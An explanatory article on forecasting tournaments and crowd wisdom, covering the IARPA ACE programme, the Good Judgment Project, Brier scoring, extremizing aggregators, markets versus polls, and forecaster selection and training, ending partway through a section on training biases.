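# Forecasting Tournaments and Crowd Wisdom in the International Journal of Forecasting

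## What were the ACE tournaments, and where were their results published?

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign probabilities to future events and the organizers score those probabilities against what happened. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored the best-known series from 2011 to 2015 under a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Participants forecast world affairs, such as whether a president would lose power, whether a country would test a nuclear device, and how high the oil price would go. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The programme drew on an idea often called the wisdom of crowds, which holds that a combination of many people's estimates is usually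 more accurate than one person's because independent errors partly cancel.

Much of the research that followed appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* (IJF), the journal of the International Institute of Forecasters. The IJF published special issues on human judgment in 2007, 2013, 2017 and 2025. The latest has 21 papers, on topics including election polls, demand planning, COVID-19 and threats to human survival. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, the opening essay by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, lists the use of "superforecasters" as one judgmental method among many, alongside prediction markets and the manual adjustment of statistical forecasts. Tournament research is a small part of what the journal publishes on judgment.

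### How the tournaments worked

Before ACE, the largest body of evidence on political forecasting came from Tetlock. In 2005 he reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who had trouble beating simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts had little reason to do their best, because the study had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get professionals to take part. ACE, by contrast, was a real competition. It followed a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report that urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts.

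IARPA funded five teams, each of which recruited its own volunteers and devised its own way of asking for and combining forecasts. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), the teams competed to submit the most accurate probabilities every day. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, count four tournaments over four years, with more than 500 questions and over a million forecasts from GJP's volunteers alone. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA funded only GJP after the second year, and GJP spent the last two seasons competing against control groups, intelligence analysts and set benchmarks.

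IARPA chose the questions, so no team could steer the contest towards topics that suited it. Each question had a closing date and a rule for settling the answer. One question was whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, with "significant" defined as 20 or more infected people and five casualties. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 150 of the 199 questions in the first two seasons had yes-or-no answers. Others had three to five possible answers, such as the winner of Taiwan's presidential election. A few were conditional, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear detonation if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would do so if the committee added none. Questions stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of a little over 100.

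The measure of success was the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper in a meteorological journal. For a question with K possible answers it is

B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_K − o_K)²

where each p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an answer, and each o is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the rest. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecaster who puts 70% on an event also puts 30% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Anyone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.50 every time. Some authors use only one of the two terms, which halves every figure, and it is easy to slip between the versions. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues writes out both terms for a correct 60% forecast but gives the total as 0.16, when the sum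 is 0.32.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p², and its slope with respect to p is 4(p − q). The slope is zero only where p equals q, so reporting a probability higher or lower than q makes the expected score worse.

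ACE averaged the scores over all the days a question was open, which rewarded forecasters for moving toward the right answer early. If an event happens on day 100, a forecaster who stays at 50% for 50 days and then moves to 90% averages 0.26, while one who does so after 10 days averages about 0.07.

However, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, notes that the daily average is no longer strictly proper when an event can close a question early. Each day weighs more in a short question than in a long one, so forecasters gain by overstating the chance of an early event. The effect can be large. If an event has a 10% chance of happening and can only happen on day 10 of a 100-day question, a forecaster minimizes their expected score by reporting about 53% during the first ten days. Few real questions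 are this lopsided, and it is unclear how far GJP's volunteers noticed or used the loophole.

The scores suggest that the questions were neither trivial nor impossible to forecast. Assigning equal probability to every possible answer would have earned a score of 0.53 on the first two seasons' questions. The 743 GJP volunteers who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions averaged 0.30, and they were on the right side of 50% on three days out of four. They were a committed group, so the average for everyone who signed up was probably somewhat worse.

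### GJP's volunteers and the choice of superforecasters

GJP recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The group was far from representative of the public. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that it was 83% male and 76% American, with an average age of 36, and that almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. On a short test of the ability to override an obvious but wrong answer, GJP's regulars scored 2.10 out of 3, compared with 2.18 for students at MIT.

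Volunteers who answered at least 25 questions were paid $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, with a $100 bonus for returning. They competed on leader boards. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, and they received their group's average score on any they skipped. This gave them a reason to answer only when they thought they knew more than their peers. In its research, the team dropped these filled-in scores and standardized the rest within each question, so that nobody could look skilled by picking easy ones.

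Random assignment set GJP's entry apart scientifically. The first season began with 2,246 people in twelve conditions, which combined three training options (none, scenario training or probability training) with four ways of working. People forecast alone, forecast alone but saw other people's forecasts, worked in teams, or traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. In the second season, GJP kept only the more effective arrangements, along with untrained and solitary forecasters for comparison.

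GJP also created an elite group, the first superforecasters, by taking the five best performers from each of the twelve conditions and putting these 60 people into five teams of 12. They are usually described as "the top 2%", although 60 out of 2,246 is nearer 3%. GJP repeated the selection after each season, choosing people by how they compared with others in the same condition rather than by a fixed score. Superforecasters also received a flattering label and much stronger teammates, so their later results reflect both their talent and this treatment. Tetlock and colleagues conceded in 2014 that they had yet to run the experiments that could separate the two.

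### By how much did GJP win?

Tetlock and colleagues put GJP's margin at 60% over the control group and 40% over the other teams. The control figure was a simple average of forecasts from people GJP had randomly assigned to work alone without training. GJP's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives margins of 60% over the control group in the first year and 78% in the second, and 30% to 70% over the university rivals. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, give a range of 35% to 72%.

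GJP's margin over the control group is more informative than its margin over its rivals, because people were assigned to the control group at random. The rivals differed from GJP in their recruits as well as their methods. Tetlock's team attributed about 10% of GJP's advantage over the rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. It credited training with a gain of about 10%, teams and markets with another 10%, and statistical combination with 35% over plain averaging. These figures have different baselines and cannot be added together, but by the winners' own estimates, statistical combination produced the largest single gain.

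That matters for the project's best-known claim, that amateurs beat professional spies. The US intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where staff with access to classified material traded with points instead of money. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and three colleagues (2016) compared it with GJP on 139 questions from the third season. GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

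The two sides combined their forecasts differently. The analysts' forecast was a market price. GJP's came from an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which took the latest forecasts of selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with better records and test results, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. In the study's comparison of the two markets, GJP's traders and the analysts performed about equally well. The plain average of GJP's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. Most of the 34.7% difference therefore seems to come from the algorithm, which the study could not test on analysts because it had no poll of them. The algorithm was also the most accurate of about twenty candidates, and Goldstein's group chose it after seeing the results, which makes any winner look better than it is. They replied that several other GJP methods came within 2% of it.

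Goldstein's study also did not isolate superforecasters. All Surveys Logit pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, yet a 2017 paper by Mellers and co-authors cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since confirmed that no such data exist for that season. They argue indirectly instead, noting that GJP gave superforecasters their own market in the fourth season and that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit. But this argument combines results from different years and different sets of questions. The 30% figure had been in print since November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported it, citing an unnamed participant. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then, so Ignatius's source may have been referring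 to other data.

Christian Ruhl, commenting on Arb's review, raised a further doubt about whom the analysts' market represented. He pointed out that analysts specialize while the questions ranged widely, so a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been trading on a question about the price of the rouble. A fair reading is that a well-weighted poll of educated volunteers, using public information, beat a thinly traded market of insiders. Goldstein's data cannot establish whether the volunteers understood the world better than the insiders.

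### Where the results appeared

*The Good Judgment Project*, by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, presented early results at a conference in 2012, and the main journal papers began to appear in 2014. At first, the experiments on people mostly went to psychology journals, and the statistical work went to journals on forecasting and decision analysis. *Psychological Science* published the 2014 paper on training and teams, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* published the 2015 profile of good forecasters, and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Ville Satopää and co-authors published a paper in the IJF on the logit method of combining forecasts, and Jonathan Baron and co-authors explained in *Decision Analysis* why combined forecasts should be more extreme.

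Later papers followed this pattern less closely. *Judgment and Decision Making* published the 2016 training experiment and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a 2021 study of what predicts skill, but it also published a paper on measurement. *An IRT forecasting model*, by Bo, Budescu and colleagues, adapted a technique from educational testing to judge forecasters while allowing for the difficulty of their questions. The journal also published David Mandel's *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a reply to a 2018 study in which Stastny and Lehner compared the analysts' market with ordinary intelligence reports. Such reports rarely state numbers, so readers had to infer the probabilities. Across the readers, the scores of these inferred forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores of the readers' own forecasts, which suggests that the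 study may have measured the readers as much as the reports.

*Management Science* also published a mix of papers: a comparison of markets and polls by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* by Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), and a statistical model by Satopää's group that splits forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information.

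The publication list in Tetlock's curriculum vitae, *Vita*, shows the IJF moving in the other direction. In 2017 the journal published a paper by Merkle and co-authors on how the choice of questions affects measured skill. In 2023 it published Satopää's analysis of why combination methods work, and a paper by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers from their exchange with the essayist Nassim Taleb. These all fit the expected pattern, but three others do not: a 2022 study by Karvetski and co-authors of the reasons top forecasters write down, the large randomized experiment in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), and a 2025 tournament on existential risk by Karger and co-authors.

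| Journal | Studies of forecasters | Methods, measurement and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* | Mellers and colleagues, 2014 | |
| *Perspectives on Psychological Science* | *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, 2015 | |
| *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* | Mellers and colleagues, 2015 | |
| *Judgment and Decision Making* | *Developing expert political judgment*, 2016; *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021 | Bo and colleagues, 2017; *Too soon to tell*, 2019 |
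| *Management Science* | Atanasov, 2017; Moore and colleagues, 2017 | Satopää, 2021 |
| *Decision Analysis* | | Baron, 2014 |
| IJF | Karvetski, 2022; *Crowd Prediction Systems*, 2024; Karger, 2025 | Satopää, 2014; Merkle, 2017; Satopää, 2023; Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2023 |

The IJF's three studies of forecasters all date from 2022 or later, and two appeared in the 2025 special issue on judgment. The table over-represents the winning team's work because Tetlock's list includes papers by GJP's rivals and critics only if he co-authored them.

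## How should many people's forecasts be combined?

An average of many people's probability forecasts is usually too cautious, so GJP's statisticians moved it towards 0% or 100%, a correction called extremizing. The right amount of extremizing depends on what the crowd's members know and how much of that knowledge they share.

### The logit aggregator

The IJF's best-known formula for this comes from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the N values together and taking the Nth root. It then raises the result to a power a and converts it back into a probability:

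G = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × p_N/(1 − p_N)]^(1/N)

P = G^a / (1 + G^a)

The name comes from the logit, the logarithm of the odds, because taking the geometric mean of odds amounts to averaging logits.

Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, which multiply to 14, and the cube root of 14 is 2.41. With a = 1 there is no extremizing, and the combined forecast is 2.41/3.41, or 71%. With a = 2 the odds become 5.81 and the forecast rises to 85%, above all three individual forecasts. An average cannot fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, however it is weighted.

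Extremizing the forecast from 71% to 85% improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.04 if the event happens, but worsens it from 1.00 to 1.46 if it does not. Because the possible loss of 0.46 is larger than the possible gain of 0.13, extremizing improves the average score only if events of this kind happen more than about 78% of the time.

Extremizing improved accuracy on GJP's questions. Satopää's team tested the formula on forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common alternatives, including the plain average, the median and the geometric mean of odds without extremizing. Sixty-nine events is a small sample, but the formula has only one adjustable number, which leaves little room for overfitting. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, also found that extremizing performed well on data from Metaculus, a public forecasting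 website.

When a question has several possible answers, probabilities combined using the geometric mean of odds need to be rescaled to add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert puts 50% on a different outcome and 25% on each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

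### Why extremizing works, and when it backfires

The average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, partly because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Errors in forecasts of a near-certain event therefore mostly pull the average down, and errors in forecasts of a very unlikely event mostly pull it up.

The other reason is that people know different things. Suppose the three forecasters above had each started at 50%, then found a separate piece of evidence that raised their forecasts to 60%, 70% and 80%. If the pieces are independent, someone who had seen all three would multiply the odds, get odds of 14 to 1, and forecast 93%. That is the same as setting a = 3. If the three had instead read the same article and interpreted it differently, they would have no separate evidence to combine, and a = 1 would be right. Most crowds are somewhere between these two cases.

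Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, modeled this formally. Each expert sees part of a common pool of information, the parts overlap to some degree, and an imaginary "oracle" sees everything that any of the experts has seen. Matching the oracle tends to require more extremizing when the group has more information in total and when its members share less of it. Unless all the forecasts are identical, extremizing is more likely to help than to harm. However, the model assumes that the experts are well calibrated, and the analysis assumes that they all start from 50%.

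Extremizing can go wrong when it pushes forecasts away from 50% instead of the event's base rate. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and a crowd has found evidence that raises its average forecast to 30%. Because 30% is below 50%, the standard formula with a = 2 lowers the forecast to about 16%, even though the evidence made the event more likely. Extremizing away from 20% would have raised the forecast to 42%.

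Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, propose a way to estimate a crowd's shared starting point when it is unknown. They ask people for their own probability and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. People whose private evidence favours the event expect others to give lower probabilities on average, and people with evidence against it expect the reverse. Only someone with no private evidence should expect the crowd to agree with them. The method therefore fits a straight line to the pairs of answers, finds the probability at which the two answers are equal, and extremizes the crowd's forecast away from it.

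The 2022 version of the paper tested this on 910 true-or-false tasks covering science statements, state capitals, artwork prices and American football trivia. The crowd's average was above 50% for 263 of the 473 false statements, so ordinary extremizing would have made those forecasts worse. Moving away from the estimated starting point was correct for 433 of the 473 false statements, but for only 270 of the 437 true ones, compared with 416 for ordinary extremizing. Overall, Peker and Wilkening's approach moved the forecast in the right direction 77% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary extremizing. None of the tasks involved forecasting world events, and it is an open question whether people can guess the crowd's view of a coup or an election as well as they can for trivia.

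### Bias, information and noise

Comparing scores shows which method does better but not why. Satopää and his co-authors developed the bias-information-noise (BIN) model to explain the difference. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the model with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should answer 25%.

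- A forecaster who learns the first toss will answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation counts as information.
- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36%. That is bias.
- A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also swing between 50% and 0%, but the swings have nothing to do with the outcome. That is noise.

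For real questions, an event happens in the model when a hidden, normally distributed quantity, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z*, information is their covariance, and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. Forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise, so they report their readings as if they had neither. With forecasts on many questions, the model can estimate all three for a group, but not for one person or one event.

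The 2021 paper applied this to GJP's training, teams and selection of superforecasters, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table gives the reduction in error from each source as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score under the model.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
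| Trained teams against trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Noise reduction contributed the most every time. This was surprising for training, which GJP had designed to correct biases such as neglecting base rates. Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut a typical comparison group's error by about half, while eliminating bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter.

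They conclude that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news. That may understate their skill at reading the news. On the model's scale, where 1 means perfect foresight, superforecasters had an information level of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for trained teams and 0.32 for untrained individuals. The model also treats whatever is left over as noise, so it may count systematic error that it fails to describe as noise. The team's simulations suggest that the estimates remain reasonably accurate when some of the model's assumptions fail.

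*Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, IJF, 2023) examined the same question for methods of combination, treating the combined forecast as if it came from one more forecaster. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so its figures are doubled here to fit a scale of 0 to 2. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, a plain average improved the typical individual's score by about 0.14 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.04 by pulling forecasts towards 50% and blurring together what different people knew. Averaging on a scale much like the logit avoided nearly all of that loss.

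Satopää and colleagues then added the three refinements in GJP's algorithm: recency, track record and recalibration (usually extremizing). Recalibration accounted for almost all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the other two accounted for the reduction in noise. Recalibration alone did about as well as all three together, but it sometimes added noise to forecasts made many weeks ahead, probably because it treated random disagreement as private knowledge.

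These results help explain why extremizing away from 50% worked for GJP despite the problem that Peker and Wilkening describe. GJP's questions mostly asked whether something would change, which happened only about a fifth of the time. Ordinary forecasters overestimated the likelihood of change, so pushing their low forecasts lower corrected this shared bias as well as pooling their information. The same formula might make forecasts less accurate on questions where change is common.

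For superforecasters, simple averages did as well as the elaborate methods except shortly before a question closed. Superforecasters worked in teams and had probably already shared most of what they knew, so the elaborate methods had little to add. Increasing the crowd from five untrained forecasters to 75 improved the averages only slightly.

### Deciding which forecasts are out of date

When a crowd can update its forecasts over several months, the old ones become a problem. GJP kept only a fixed share of forecasts, choosing the most recent. In the last season, its main algorithm used the latest 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams and the latest 73% from elite teams. But because news arrives unevenly, a fixed share may discard good forecasts in a quiet month and keep outdated ones after a crisis.

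*Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) takes a weighted median of the forecasts, weighting each by the probability that it was made after the last shift in opinion. To estimate that probability, the method first assumes a one-in-ten chance of a shift between any forecast and the next, which makes older forecasts count for steadily less. Then, for every point at which the last shift could have happened, it sorts the forecasts before and after that point into five bands from 0% to 100% and calculates how well two separate patterns of opinion explain the data.

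Hassoun and colleagues give the example of a 2017 Metaculus question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Forecasters were very active in early August, and their forecasts shifted. By October, the method gave forecasts made after that point weights of 0.8 to 1.0 and earlier ones less than 0.25. Hassoun and colleagues report that the method outperformed standard ones across 650 Metaculus questions. It needs no information about who made each forecast, so it suits open websites, but in its present form it ignores differences in skill.

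### Markets against polls

A prediction market needs no formula for combining forecasts, since traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and co-authors randomly assigned more than 2,400 GJP volunteers to markets or prediction polls. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But once the researchers weighted and recalibrated the poll forecasts, polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets, especially early in long questions.

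*Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov's later study in the IJF, found a much smaller difference. It used 136 questions from the fourth season to compare elite forecasters (139 in team polls and 122 in a market) with ordinary crowds more than three times as large (430 and 404, respectively).

| Mean Brier score | Elite crowd | Larger ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls, full algorithm | 0.156 | 0.203 |
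| Team polls, plain average | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Market price | 0.173 | 0.215 |

Choosing elite forecasters improved scores by about 0.045, or 21%, while choosing polls over markets improved them by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Even the plain average of the elite polls scored better than the full algorithm applied to the ordinary ones. In this comparison, the choice of people mattered more than statistical combination, which GJP had credited with its largest gain. Elite crowds scored better because they could more accurately distinguish events that would happen from events that would not, while calibration was similar in all four groups.

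Atanasov's team drew random pairs of elite teams, with just 24 to 28 people in each pair. For every pair they tried, the plain average of the members' forecasts beat the full algorithm applied to all 430 ordinary poll forecasters. But these elite forecasters were unusually active, typically answering more than 70% of the questions and updating often. A manager should expect less accurate forecasts from 25 good forecasters who have less time.

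Part of the small gap between markets and polls came from extremizing, which the algorithm applied to polls but not to market prices. Extremizing the elite market's prices with the setting used for the elite polls (a = 1.32) improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161.

Elite forecasters were not randomly assigned either. Veterans, who already had elite status in the third season, could choose between polls and the market, and 85 of 107 chose polls. Newcomers mostly stayed with the system they had qualified in. As a result, veterans made up 61% of the elite polls but only 18% of the elite market. In the third season, veterans had scored 0.02 to 0.025 better than newcomers as individuals. If that advantage carried over to the combined forecasts, it would explain about 0.01 of the polls' 0.017 lead. There is therefore reasonably good evidence for a tie, but only weak evidence that polls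 are better for elite crowds.

The difference from the 2017 result probably lies in the design of the market. The earlier experiment used a continuous double auction, in which people trade only with each other and a trader may find nobody on the other side. The fourth-season markets used a logarithmic market scoring rule, a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which a computer is always ready to trade. It sets the price of a "yes" contract by the formula

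price = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that people have bought, and b controls how strongly the price responds. GJP set b at 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market would then raise the price from $50.00 to $59.87.

In its third season, GJP randomly assigned 664 people to the auction and 679 to the automated market. Across 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245. The auction did worst on questions with few traders, and it did relatively badly soon after a question opened, as Hanson's theory predicts. The correlation with the number of traders was weak, at 0.17. The reconciliation of the two studies is plausible but unproven, because GJP never compared the auction, the automated market and the polls in a single randomized experiment.

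Atanasov's team also asked whether polls or markets are better at identifying good forecasters. In the third season, all the elite forecasters worked in polls, including 21 who had qualified by making money in a market. These former traders did as well as newcomers who had qualified through polls, which suggests that their skill was not limited to trading. But there were so few of them that a difference of around 0.02 in either direction can't be ruled out, and that is close to the whole advantage of veterans over newcomers. Among ordinary forecasters, polls were clearly more reliable. The correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can determine how well a trader does that year. An organization that wants to build an elite crowd from scratch therefore has good reason to start with a poll.

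### Language models

Metaculus also scores AI forecasters against people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 was the leading model, AI appeared to be approaching the site's combined public forecast but was still far behind its professional forecasters. Newer models may have since closed some or all of that gap.

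## Can good forecasters be identified, trained and helped by teams?

In GJP's fourth season, small crowds of elite forecasters beat much larger ordinary ones, so organizations have good reason to find such people or train their own. GJP identified them by their past scores, which is the most reliable method but slow. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise that organizers with enough resources recruit thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

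It takes many questions to tell which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose that unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.34, a gap about as large as the one between GJP's veteran superforecasters and newcomers. After 25 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 22% chance of having the better score. After 100 questions, the chance is about 9%.

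### Signs of skill that appear sooner

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible signs of skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour during the tournament, psychological tests, and expertise. Papers in the IJF have examined three signs that can be measured before outcomes are known.

The simplest sign of a good forecaster is which questions they choose to answer. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, added these choices to a statistical model that estimates ability from forecasts. They found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that including the choices improved the model's estimates. Mellers and colleagues report that in the second season of the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters answered 95 questions on average, while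 members of ordinary teams answered 61. The superforecasters' special status may explain some of that gap. The number of questions answered can also mislead when people work under different conditions. For example, members of ordinary teams answered fewer questions than solitary forecasters but were more accurate. And if organizers selected people by this measure, anyone could improve their chances by carelessly answering more questions.

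Another sign of a good forecaster is the way they explain their forecasts. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for two habits in these explanations. One is the use of comparison classes, groups of similar past cases that show how often something tends to happen. The other is dialectical complexity, which means weighing opposing considerations instead of only giving reasons for one side. To detect comparison classes, the team trained a model on 200 explanations, half of which used one. The model learned to identify them from words such as "year", "last" and "average".

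The paper's preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, reports that among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.18 with comparison classes and 0.12 with the length of the explanation. In GJP's data, the correlations were 0.28 for complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. But the GJP figures pool untrained individuals with trained teams and superforecasters, and GJP taught its trainees to use comparison classes, so the figures partly reflect who had received training. The online workers all forecast under the same conditions, so their results are a better guide to screening recruits, though a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

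Coaching can also make people write like good forecasters without making them much better at forecasting. In the fourth season, GJP judged some volunteers on how closely their explanations followed its training guidelines. This increased their use of comparison classes about as much as training or teamwork did, but it improved their standardized accuracy by only 0.04, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. Explanations are therefore probably most informative when forecasters do not know how the organizers will use them.

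Organizers can test for the third sign, coherence, before anyone makes a forecast. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. Someone who gives a coup a 30% chance by June but only a 20% chance by December is incoherent, because any coup that happens by June has also happened by December. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces a questionnaire about such rules, the Coherence Forecasting Scale. In three tournaments, including one on a public forecasting website, people who did better on the questionnaire also forecast more accurately. Scores predicted accuracy better than any other psychological or demographic measure the researchers collected.

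The competing predictors may have been weak, though. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) examined all four seasons of GJP and found that most measures of personality and thinking style had very small effects or none, although Mellers and colleagues had named cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness as important predictors of accuracy in the first two seasons. A coherence test is still harder to game than counting questions or analysing explanations, because its questions have right answers.

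Organizers can also score forecasts on questions that haven't resolved yet by comparing them with the crowd's. If the crowd says 80%, a forecaster who says 70% gets a provisional score of 2 × (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.02, and one who says 30% gets 0.50. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article about a short skills test from the Forecasting Research Institute, methods of this kind identify good forecasters almost as well as actual outcomes do. But they penalize people who disagree with the crowd and turn out to be right. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) also aims to find talent sooner.

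### What training improved

The evidence on training is stronger than that on spotting talent, because GJP randomly assigned volunteers to training. In the first season, some took a module on scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid overpredicting change. Others took a module on probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates, and errors such as overconfidence. Each module lasted about 45 minutes. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

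| Average Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 1: alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Season 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Season 1: team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Season 1: team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Season 2: alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Season 2: alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
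| Season 2: team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Season 2: team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Season 2: superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training helped at every stage in the first season. In the second, its effect was statistically significant only in the middle period. By then, the untrained group included some people who had taken the scenario module the year before, which probably made the effect look smaller.

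GJP's 2016 paper on training covered all four seasons. Among people who worked alone, probability training improved scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years, though it took less than an hour. The analysis included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. If training affected who stayed active, the trained and untrained groups were no longer strictly comparable.

It is less clear which parts of the training helped. In the final season, trained volunteers ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy, and the advice on political reasoning showed no benefit. But the boxes were an unreliable record of what people did. In Karvetski and colleagues' preprint, forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes correlated at only 0.29 with the software's assessment,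 and predicted accuracy less than half as well as that assessment did (0.15 compared with 0.33).

Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025), in *How does training improve individual forecasts?*, asked which biases training corrects. They distinguished two types. Compensatory bias runs in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale, as when people give probabilities that are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones. Non-compensatory bias runs in the same direction everywhere, as when people overestimate the chance of every kind of event. An earlier poster on the project, *How does training reduce miscalibration?* (2021), sets out a model that separates them:

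ln[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁ × ln[F/(1 − F)]

Here F is the forecast and P is how often such events happen. With no bias, b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 1. A b₁ below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a negative b₀ means they are too high at every level.

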